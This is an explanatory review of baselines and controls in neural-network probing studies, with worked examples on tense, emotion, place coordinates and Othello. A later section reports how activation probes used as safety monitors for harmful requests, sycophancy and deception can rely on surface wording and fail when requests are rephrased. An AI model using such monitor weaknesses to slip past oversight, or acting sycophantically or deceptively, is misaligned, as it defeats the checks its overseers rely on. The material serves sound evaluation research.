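# Baselines and controls for probing studies, and fixing them before the main experiment

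## What a probe measures and why its score needs a comparison

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the activations inside a neural network. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. If a probe can tell from the activations alone whether the input sentence was in the past or the present tense, the activations must differ systematically between the two kinds of sentence. The researcher has then learned something about what information the network carries. The method took shape in natural language processing and computer vision in the mid-2010s. Researchers have since used it to recover parse trees, factual knowledge and signs of truthfulness from the activations of language models, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes.

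A probing experiment produces a score, usually the share of unseen inputs that the probe labels correctly. A high score doesn't by itself show that the network has learned the property being probed, because there are other ways to get one. Ruling them out requires comparing the score with others.

### A probing experiment, step by step

A good small example comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They asked whether networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector keep track of the tense of its main verb. For one of their networks the experiment ran like this:

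1. They took a network with a job of its own, an eight-layer convolutional encoder that they had trained to translate English into French on about two million sentences of European Parliament proceedings.
2. They collected 120,000 other sentences from a corpus of books and labelled each "past" or "present", using an automatic parser to find the main verb and its form. Each label covered half the sentences.
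3. They ran every sentence through the network and recorded its representation, which is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a given layer and position (here, one vector for the whole sentence).
4. They trained a probe, itself a small neural network, to predict the label from the vector, using 100,000 of the sentences.
5. They scored the probe on 10,000 sentences that it had not seen. It got 87.9 percent right.

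The 100,000 sentences are the training set, used to fit the probe's weights, and the 10,000 used for the final score are the test set. The remaining 10,000 are the development (or validation) set, used for choices such as how large to make the probe, when to stop training it and which layer to read. The test set is separate because the researcher keeps whichever options happened to do well on the development set, which inflates the score there. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) uses 150,000 sentences for training, 25,000 for development and 25,000 for testing, whereas *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports accuracies on the development set of its corpus. Reporting development accuracy hardly matters when probes differ by twenty points, but it could decide which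 of two layers looks better when they differ by half a point.

A random split may also make the test too easy. Conneau and colleagues put each main verb form in only one of the three sets. Otherwise the probe could learn that "walked" goes with "past" and reuse that pairing at test time.

### Belinkov's notation and the question of 87.8

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives each part of such an experiment a symbol.

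| Symbol | Meaning | In the tense experiment |
|---|---|---|
| f | the original model, which maps an input x to an output y | the translation network |
| D_O | the original dataset, for training f | the European Parliament sentences |
| f_l(x) | the representation of x at layer l of f | the sentence vector |
| g | the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a property z | the tense classifier |
| D_P | the probing dataset, inputs x with labels z | the 120,000 sentences from books |
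| PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) | the probing performance | 87.9 percent |

The last row shows that the score depends on four things. A high value may be due to any of them, but the researcher usually wants to credit only f and what it learned from D_O.

Belinkov then imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The tense experiment's score differs from this by only a tenth of a point, and the other scores Conneau and colleagues published on the same test show why the question is fair.

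| What makes the prediction | Accuracy on tense (%) |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the same label | 50.0 |
| A classifier that sees only the sentence's length | 56.5 |
| A classifier that sees only which words occur, weighted by frequency | 77.7 |
| A probe on the same kind of network with random weights | 78.2 |
| The parser's own labels, as checked by a person | 85.0 |
| **A probe on the translation network** | **87.9** |
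| A probe on the average of the sentence's static word embeddings | 89.1 |
| A probe on the same kind of network, trained to output parse trees | 91.5 |

A score of 87.9 is well above chance and ten points better than word counts, but averaged static embeddings do slightly better. Static embeddings are fixed vectors, one per word and the same in every context, learned from which words occur together. Averaging them discards word order. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a predictor can do well by detecting the tense of the verbs in general without finding the main one.

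The 87.9 is still correct, and tense is recoverable from the translation network's vectors. But the table shows that we can't infer from this score alone that the network identifies the main verb.

### Baselines, controls and skylines

A baseline is a simpler predictor whose score the probe has to beat, such as the length classifier or the averaged embeddings above. A control is a changed version of the experiment that shows how high the score would be if a given rival explanation were true. For example, if the labels are shuffled at random and the probe is retrained, its score cannot come from a link between vectors and tense. The distinction is loose, since most authors call the network with random weights a baseline even though it works like a control, repeating the experiment on an untrained network.

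A skyline is an estimate of the best score attainable on the task. Belinkov lists three ways to get one: measure human accuracy, take the best published result, or train a dedicated model to predict z directly from x. Without a skyline, a researcher cannot tell whether a probe that scores 80 percent is well below the best attainable score or close to the limit set by the labels.

Skylines need care too. Three rows of the tense table are above the human figure, which Conneau and colleagues got by having one author check the parser's labels on 200 test sentences, of which 85 percent were right. One of the three rows is the network that outputs parse trees. It had learned from the same parser that supplied the labels, and they conclude that it had picked up the parser's mistakes along with its grammar. The other two rows may be higher only by chance, because a sample of 200 leaves an uncertainty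 of about five points either way.

Probing studies have reported upper and lower bounds from the start. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on static embeddings in seven languages to predict properties such as part of speech, case and tense. He reported a lower bound, the score from always guessing the most common class, and an approximate upper bound, the score from giving each word its most frequent label in the training data. The static vector for "put" is the same in the present and past tense, so a classifier that sees only this vector cannot do better than guessing the word's most frequent label. A network that reads context can use the rest of the sentence to improve on that guess, so for such a network the same score is a lower bound.

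### Rival explanations of a high score

Four explanations compete with the one that the researcher hopes for:

- Skewed labels: one label is so common that guessing it every time scores well.
- Cues in the text: the words of the input give the property away, and any vector that preserves them would do.
- The network's shape: any network of this design passes the information on, whatever its training.
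- The probe itself: the probe has learned the task from its own training data, using the representation for little more than telling the inputs apart.

In Belinkov's notation, skewed labels and text cues come from the probing dataset D_P. The network's architecture is part of the original model f but does not depend on its training data D_O, and the probe's own learning is part of the probe g.

Each of these has turned up in practice. Skew is the easiest to see. Köhn remarks that the guessing baseline was already fairly high on tasks with few classes, such as grammatical number. Adi and colleagues gave a classifier a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had it predict which word came first. The classifier reached 70 percent accuracy, against 50 for guessing, even when the sentence vector was a plain average of word vectors, which keeps no record of order. They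 suggest a text cue as the reason: some words tend to come before others in natural language, so the two words alone help predict their order. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) mentions a more recent variant, in which a very accurate probe turns out to exploit the format of the task.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, showed how much a network's architecture can contribute to a probe's score. They put linear probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' test error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

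Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. They therefore measure how well a probe learns random labels for words, and call the gap between its performance on the real task and on the random one "selectivity".

### Four claims that papers draw from a probe

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from good probing scores, often using some of the same words to describe them. Belinkov notes that terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" tend to appear without precise definitions. At least four claims are worth distinguishing, because evidence for one may not support another.

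The weakest claim is that the property can be decoded, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the representation. A network computes its representation f_l(x) from the input x, so the representation cannot hold more information about a property z than the input does: I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a sentence's words reveal its tense, decoding the tense from the representation shows only that the network has kept it. Sometimes that is enough. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model that may retain the speaker's identity, where the possibility of recovering it is already a privacy problem.

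A stronger claim is that the property is easy to decode. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the photograph. Linear probes had a validation error of 99 percent at the input and 31 percent at the deepest layer they probed. Information about the class cannot increase between those points, but it becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. How easy a property is to decode therefore depends on the kind of probe, and also on how the researcher words the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black were 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the stones were instead labeled "mine" for the player to move and "yours" for the opponent, accuracy reached 99 percent. A researcher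 who tried only the first wording might have concluded that the board was not linearly encoded, which is why *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed probe as weak evidence of absence.

A high probe score alone does not show that training put the property in the representation. Conneau and colleagues write that a successful tense probe means the encoder "is storing readable tense information". "Readable" is fine, but "storing" suggests that the encoder acquired the information, and their own results make this doubtful for some architectures. A probe on one of their recurrent networks scored 89.2 percent on tense when the network had random weights and 89.5 percent after it had learned to translate into French. The same training raised the score for the convolutional network in the worked example by nearly ten points. Both networks took pretrained word embeddings as input, so even with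 random weights they drew on earlier training.

The most ambitious claim is that the network uses the property in producing its own output. No baseline can establish this, because the probe is trained after the network and its accuracy does not measure what the network does next. Testing the claim requires changing the representation and observing the output. Belinkov describes two such experiments with different results. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and found that removing a property may do little harm to the model's predictions even when a probe decodes it very well. So a probe sometimes finds what the network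 uses, but its score is not enough to tell when.

### From the first probes to the doubts of 2018 to 2021

Belinkov suggests that the first probing studies may have been Köhn's and one by Gupta and colleagues, both from 2015 and both on static embeddings. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the hidden states of translation networks, while Alain and Bengio independently proposed the same idea for vision and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe 2016 to 2019 as the
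period when probing flourished and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Doubts began in 2018, when Zhang and Bowman found that probes for part of speech did almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels and compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. In 2020 Voita and Titov, and Pimentel and colleagues, restated the problem in terms of information theory and description length, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) interprets as a sharper version of the same concern. In 2021 Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that probes could find a property even in networks trained on data where it didn't help with the task. Belinkov's review collected these objections the same year and advised setting upper and lower bounds and considering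 proper controls.

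## Chance, shuffled labels and text-only baselines

The simplest baselines don't use the network's activations. Those that use only the labels show whether skewed labels could explain a probe's high score, and those that use the input text show whether cues in the text could explain it. The same probe can look excellent or unremarkable depending on which of these baselines the researcher reports.

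### Uniform chance and the majority class

Uniform chance is 1/k, the accuracy expected from picking one of k labels at random with equal probability. The majority-class score is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. With two labels it is max(P(y=1), P(y=0)), in the notation of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026).

Uniform chance equals the majority-class score when all labels are equally common, and is lower otherwise. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, sorted 188 test stories by which of twelve emotions the character feels. Guessing uniformly gets 8.3 percent of them right, and always guessing the most frequent emotion gets 11.2 percent. The gap is larger when the labels are less balanced. If 90 percent of the requests in a two-label dataset are harmless, uniform chance is 50 percent and the majority-class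 score is 90 percent, so a probe that scores 88 percent is well above uniform chance but does worse than labeling every request harmless.

Some measures already account for skew. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for any predictor whose scores are unrelated to the labels, however common each label is. For numeric targets, researchers usually report R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of zero, and a worse predictor gives a negative value. Neither measure corrects for cues in the text that predict the target.

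### What shuffled labels can detect

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, retrains the same probe and scores it on the test set. The representations, label frequencies and probe capacity stay the same, but shuffling removes the relation between vectors and labels, so the probe should score at about chance.

If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores above chance, something in the procedure is wrong. According to *Excess Separability*, the fault is usually in how the researcher standardised the activations or divided the items into folds. The control can also show the effect of choosing among many probes. If a researcher tries thirty layers and keeps whichever did best on the test set, a shuffled run that repeats the whole search will score somewhat above chance.

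A shuffled-label control can't detect a probe that only picks up keywords, and it misses some kinds of memorising. Shuffling breaks the link between labels and words as well as the link between labels and activations, so a keyword probe falls to chance just as a probe that reads meaning does. To see how it misses memorising, suppose "keys" occurs in both training and test sentences, always as a plural. A probe can memorise "keys" and do well on the test, but shuffling sentence by sentence gives the word inconsistent labels, so the control stays at chance despite the memorising. Hewitt and Liang responded to this problem with a control task in which each word keeps one random label everywhere. Splitting the data more carefully also helps. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) put nearly all prompts that share a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers in the same fold.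 Their shuffled-label probes stayed below 56 percent on tasks where guessing gets 50.

### Shuffling within groups

A tense dataset might take half its sentences from novels, where 80 percent are in the past tense, and half from instruction manuals, where 20 percent are. A probe that can only tell novels from manuals scores 80 percent. If the researcher shuffles labels across the whole dataset, each source becomes half past and half present, so the control scores 50 percent and the 30-point margin seems to reflect information about tense. If the researcher shuffles labels within each source instead, the novels remain 80 percent past and the manuals 20 percent. A probe retrained on these labels can still learn to recognise novels, so the control also scores 80 percent and the margin is zero.

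Shuffling labels within groups preserves any relationship between group and label and removes the rest. He et al. used this kind of shuffle to test whether the rows of a language model's output matrix, one per token in the vocabulary, contain information about categories such as words for animals. Since some categories may contain more frequent or shorter words, they shuffled the category labels only among tokens that were similar in frequency, length and a few other respects.

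*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) also uses a within-group shuffle as its basic control. The study probed video question-answering models for whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence for the answer. Over nine tests, the shuffled AUC ranged from 0.484 to 0.578. On the test with the highest shuffled AUC, the probe scored 0.827, so its margin over the control was 0.25. Assuming a chance level of 0.5 would have given a margin of 0.33.

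Shuffling labels within a group changes nothing if every item in the group has the same label, as when a label describes a whole document and the items are its sentences. The researcher then has to swap labels between whole groups.

### Controls that are at chance by construction

Some controls are guaranteed to score at chance. In one design, Ben-Ami and colleagues pair two questions with two stretches of the same video in all four ways. Each stretch contains the evidence for only one of the questions, so it appears once with the label "ready" and once with "not ready". A predictor that sees only the frames has to give a stretch the same score both times, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

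Running such a predictor tests the code but adds no evidence about the network. A result of 0.5 confirms that the code paired the items as intended, and any other result means there is a bug. But because neither the frames nor the question alone can predict the label, the probe's AUC of 0.727 must come from combining them. Ben-Ami and colleagues separate values fixed by the design, like this 0.5, from measured ones. When they showed the models a growing portion of each video from the same dataset, a probe on the raw image patches got 0.544, and on short clips from another dataset it got 0.654. The design did not fix these two values, so beating them is stronger evidence about the network.

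### What 20 permutations can show

One shuffled run gives one score, which may be high or low by luck. Repeating the shuffle B times gives a distribution of scores, and from it a p-value, which is how often a score this high would turn up if labels and vectors were unrelated. *Excess Separability* uses the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

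The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is one more possible ordering of the labels if they have nothing to do with the vectors. If the real probe beats every shuffled run, p is therefore 1/(1 + B), its lowest possible value. With 20 permutations that is 1/21, or 0.048, which is barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. A single shuffled run that ties with the real one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. A researcher who tests 29 layers and divides the threshold by 29 to correct for the number of tests needs at least 579 permutations before any layer can pass.

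The probe has to be retrained for each permutation. In simulations with no real effect and a threshold of 5 percent, a test that resampled the items but kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives up to 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 percent for permutations with a retrained probe. Retraining can be fast. In ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes the matrix once, then does one multiplication per permutation, so a thousand permutations take seconds on a laptop.

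A tiny p-value still only says that the score isn't luck. A word-count classifier would often get one too.

### One emotion probe, four baselines

*From Encoding to Generation*, by Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (October 2026), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They ran 4,000 short descriptions of situations through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and averaged the activations over each description. There were 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger. They trained probes on 80 percent of the descriptions, chose the layer by cross-validation within that portion, and tested on the remaining 800.

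| Predictor | Accuracy (%) | Best probe's margin over it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 10.0 | 53.6 |
| Same probe, shuffled training labels | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| Probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5 | 9.1 |
| Word counts from the text (TF-IDF) | 54.6 | 9.0 |
| **Best probe, layer 11** | **63.6** | |

The margin is about 54 points over chance and 9 over the text-only baseline. The shuffled-label score of 10.6 is within sampling error of 10 on 800 items, so the pipeline is sound. This check doesn't explain the 53 points above that score, but the two middle rows show that most of them are available from which words occur, either as counts or as an average of the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any processing.

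Nine points is still well outside sampling error, which is about 1.7 points for each score, and Bollepally and colleagues report the comparisons with both chance and word counts in their abstract. But a 9-point gain over word counts from the model's middle layers is a much more modest finding than a score six times better than chance. The gain is also uneven. When they trained separate probes on pairs of emotions, the probe beat word counts by 10.5 points on furious and grateful, but on afraid and terrified it scored 60.3 percent and word counts scored 61.4.

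### What goes into a text-only baseline

TF-IDF, the method in the table, turns each text into a list of word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word. Researchers often add n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words or characters. The baseline should get the same training items, labels and test set as the probe, since more labels can raise its score. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000.

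A weak text baseline makes a probe look better than it is, so it makes sense to try several and report the best. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried four on a set of safe and unsafe requests. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.51, single words 0.68, and sequences of three to five characters 0.73. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the majority class and a text classifier, and reports the probe's margin over the strongest baseline. Its text features include word pairs, question length, capitalised words and whether the question mentions a year.

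Keyword counts can underestimate how well vocabulary alone separates two sets of sentences. Barenholtz compared sentences that describe pain with matched sentences that don't. An earlier review had found that keyword baselines separated them with an AUC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the difference wasn't lexical. Averaged static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88, and probes on 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. Static embeddings place related words near one another, so a classifier trained on sentences containing "knife" can do better on test sentences containing "blade".

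When a probing study compares two sets of items that were collected separately, a probe can tell them apart by any difference in topic or style. This can happen in studies of contamination, which look for benchmark questions that were in a model's training data. Das and colleagues found that on several datasets built for this purpose, a classifier that never used the model could separate the two sets well, because the datasets' makers had split them by publication date. *Excess Separability* therefore calls for a baseline that is the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the sets. Its own baseline combines averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and likelihood scores from a second model that hasn't seen the items.

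Adding features to a baseline can weaken it and so inflate the probe's margin over it. In simulations with no real effect, enlarging the baseline from 96 features to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65 to 57 percent, because it had to fit many more weights to the same few hundred items. The probe's margin grew as a result, and the false positive rate of a test based on that margin rose from 3 to 99 percent.

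### Barenholtz's reanalysis of places and dates

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the Llama-2 language models to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. The R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for years, and they described what they had found as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz asked how much of this static embeddings could do. His procedure for the main comparison was:

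1. Take the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, with their division into training and test items.
2. Represent each name by the average of its words' static embeddings. One set of embeddings was GloVe, learned from six billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text.
3. Give each name by itself to Llama-2-7B and record the activations at its last token, choosing the layer (the 24th) with training data only.
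4. Fit ridge regression to each representation and score both on the same test items.

His Llama-2 probes came within about 0.01 of the published results. On the shared test items, they had an R² of 0.88 for both latitude and longitude, while GloVe had 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For year of death, the Llama-2 probes had 0.78 and GloVe had 0.50. The activations' extra dimensions don't explain the gap, since reducing them to 300 dimensions, the same as GloVe, lowered R² by at most 0.02.

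Llama-2 is clearly better. To find out what it is better at, Barenholtz built an oracle that is given each place's true country and always predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models, even though it gives Marseille and Lille the same coordinates. A high R² on this dataset therefore requires little more than getting the country right. To measure how well the predictions separate places within a country, he subtracted the country averages from both the predicted and true coordinates and correlated the remainders. The oracle scores zero on this by definition. Llama-2 had correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. The results for years were similar, with nearly all the variance between centuries and no representation getting above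 0.12 within a century.

Averaging the word vectors in a name gives two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added static entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures, and all the scores below are for those items.

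| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error (km) | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
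| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2's on years, but they locate places less precisely, with a median error twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's.

Another of his results is more favorable to the language models than the within-country correlations in the table. When he removed everything in Llama-2's activations that was linearly predictable from the country and trained a new probe on the remainder, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Presumably ordering places within a country did little to improve the original probe's fit, because nearly all the variance it could explain was between countries. When he also removed the structure shared with static embeddings, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the within-country ordering that the new probe found is not linearly available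 from averaged word vectors. However, when a continent was left out of training, every representation did worse on it than predicting the mean.

Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even of items the probe hasn't seen, doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He doesn't claim that language models lack models of the world. Their remaining advantage could come from a richer record of which words go together or from something of a different kind, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The comparisons also don't bear on experiments that change the activations and observe what the model does.

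The obvious objection is that the entity vectors are given each entity's identity, while Llama-2 sees a name and has to work out what it refers to, which is arguably a large part of the task. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz accepts both points and offers the entity vectors as an existence proof that, once the right referent is supplied, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance. That seems right, but the averaged word vectors are then the only comparison with equal inputs, and they perform much worse.

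GloVe learned its vectors from billions of words, so its success shows that a probe can read a place's rough location without a model processing the name in context. The results don't settle whether language models contain a map, because someone who thinks GloVe itself contains a crude one could accept every result and still say that language models contain a better one.

### How much is left above the text

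Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reaches a more favourable verdict on the same place probes with a baseline that has learned nothing from a corpus. It sees only how each name is spelled, as counts of sequences of two to four characters. Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score attainable from the full input the ceiling, and reports how far the probe gets from one to the other:

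U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, about as good as the averaged embeddings, although Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors. The published probes closed 63 to 77 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect R² of 1. For places within New York City, spelling alone gave 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on the small Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the large one, so borough names and street numbers could account for all of the probes' performance there.

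By the same calculation, the emotion probe covers 20 percent of the distance from the word-count baseline to perfect accuracy. This probably understates the probe's performance, since nobody could sort "afraid" from "terrified" perfectly, and a lower ceiling would raise the percentage.

For the network trained on records of Othello games, Garg used a simple predictor that takes into account which player placed each disc but ignores later flips. It labels squares as black, white or empty with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for a linear probe on the network. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" or empty, the predictor gets 81 percent and the linear probe gets 99, so in this case the probe does detect the effect of the flips.

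### Harmful requests, truthfulness and deception

The choice of baseline matters in practice when the probe is meant to be a safety monitor. A probe that detects harmful requests by their vocabulary may be no better than a keyword filter, and may fail on requests phrased differently.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with n-gram classifiers on public collections of harmful and ordinary requests. Tsatsos used XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and then OR-Bench, a second benchmark on which the probes had not been trained. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports TF-IDF results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Garg computed text-only baselines for Chen and colleagues' probes of a user's age, gender, education and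 social status, and for Marks and Tegmark's probes of whether a statement is true.

| Property and test | Measure | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same sources in training and test (Wang and colleagues) | accuracy | 0.84–1.00 | above 0.98 |
| Harmful requests, XSTest (Tsatsos) | AUC | 0.73 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Harmful requests, OR-Bench (Tsatsos) | AUC | 0.64 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*) | AUC | 0.91–0.97 | 0.01–0.03 higher |
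| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*) | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | 0.03–0.08 higher |
| User attributes (Garg) | accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth, trained on comparisons of numbers, tested on translations (Garg) | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The text classifier comes close to the probe where the two classes use different words. It falls behind where the dataset's makers have removed those differences, or where a change of topic between training and test makes them unhelpful. Similarly, in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a method based on activations had 0.97. Classifiers that use word counts often misclassify phrases like "not bad".

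A tie with the text baseline doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues. Garg points out that the conversations behind the user-attribute probes came from role-play written to reveal the attribute, so the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by rewriting harmful requests to keep the form but remove the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewritten requests as harmless, but 83 to 100 percent after a paraphrase also changed the phrasing. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests also detected at most 31 percent of those in another, HarmBench. These results are good evidence that the probes had learned the style of the requests.

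Tsatsos's results are more encouraging but still mixed. On XSTest, the probe outperformed the text-only baseline in every fold for all four base models. On OR-Bench, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a probe separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well, but with the threshold set on those requests, it blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

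In a truthfulness benchmark, surface features of the text may reveal which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a set of questions each paired with a true and a false answer. A classifier given only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, and not the question, got 68.9 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the Marks and Tegmark data, Garg's text floor was 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so high accuracy within those sets is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Transfer to other topics, as in the table's last row, is much better evidence.

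Studies of deception sometimes use a large language model as the text baseline. *Caught in the Act* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to judge whether an argument is deceptive. This comparison helps in deciding whether a probe is worth deploying, but a capable model reading the full text is closer to an upper bound on performance than to a test for shallow cues. A probe could lose to GPT-4o and still use far more than vocabulary, or beat it by exploiting a quirk of the dataset that GPT-4o had no training examples to learn from. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses prompted and fine-tuned language models as competitors and a TF-IDF classifier as a lower bound. The classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation sets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) gives text baselines a harder test, with 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer about which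 capabilities a request needs. A probe got all three parts of the label right for 60 percent of the queries, while three text baselines, one built on sentence embeddings, did so for 36 to 39 percent.

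## Untrained models as baselines

An untrained network can show how much of a probe's score comes from the network's design, which text-only baselines can't. Researchers take a network of the same architecture with random weights, run the same inputs through it and train the same kind of probe on its activations. If this probe does nearly as well as the original one, the original score is poor evidence that the network learned the property. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a good deal of information from random features.

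### Why random weights still give high scores

Before training, a language model's embedding table holds a random vector for each word. The vector for "dog" has no meaning, but it is the same every time "dog" occurs and differs from every other word's vector, so it identifies the word. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn that this vector usually goes with the label "noun".

The layers above mix in the neighbouring words. In a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, the activations at word t are

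h_t = φ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

where x_t is the word's embedding, h_{t−1} the activations at the previous word, φ a fixed nonlinear function, and W and U weight matrices. If W and U are random, h_t is a scrambled combination of the current word and the words before it, but scrambling erases little. "Walk" after "the" still produces a different vector from "walk" after "to", and a probe can learn that one is a noun and the other a verb. In an untrained transformer, attention mixes in other tokens in much the same way, and each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, so the word itself remains recoverable.

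*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) relates this to reservoir computing, an older technique in which engineers leave a random recurrent network untrained and train only a classifier on its activations. People have used it for speech recognition and predicting time series.

### What happened when the probe had fewer labels

The early experiments with untrained text encoders mostly used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language models. The problem those experiments exposed remains, even though their scores are out of date.

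Zhang and Bowman compared how much syntax recurrent networks learn from four training tasks: language modelling, English–German translation, predicting neighbouring sentences, and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). They kept the genre and amount of text the same across tasks. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on about 50,000 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, which has 45 possible tags, and its "supertag", which describes how the word combines with its neighbours and has 1,327 possible values. The baselines were two networks with random weights and a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag.

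They repeated the probing with 10 percent and 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The table gives accuracy for the first layer of the language model trained on the most text (63 million sentences) and of one untrained network. The other untrained network came within about a point of these scores.

| Task and share of the probe's training data | Lookup table (%) | Untrained network (%) | Language model (%) | Language model's lead over untrained (points) |
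|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Part of speech, 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech, 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Supertags, 10 percent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags, 1 percent | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

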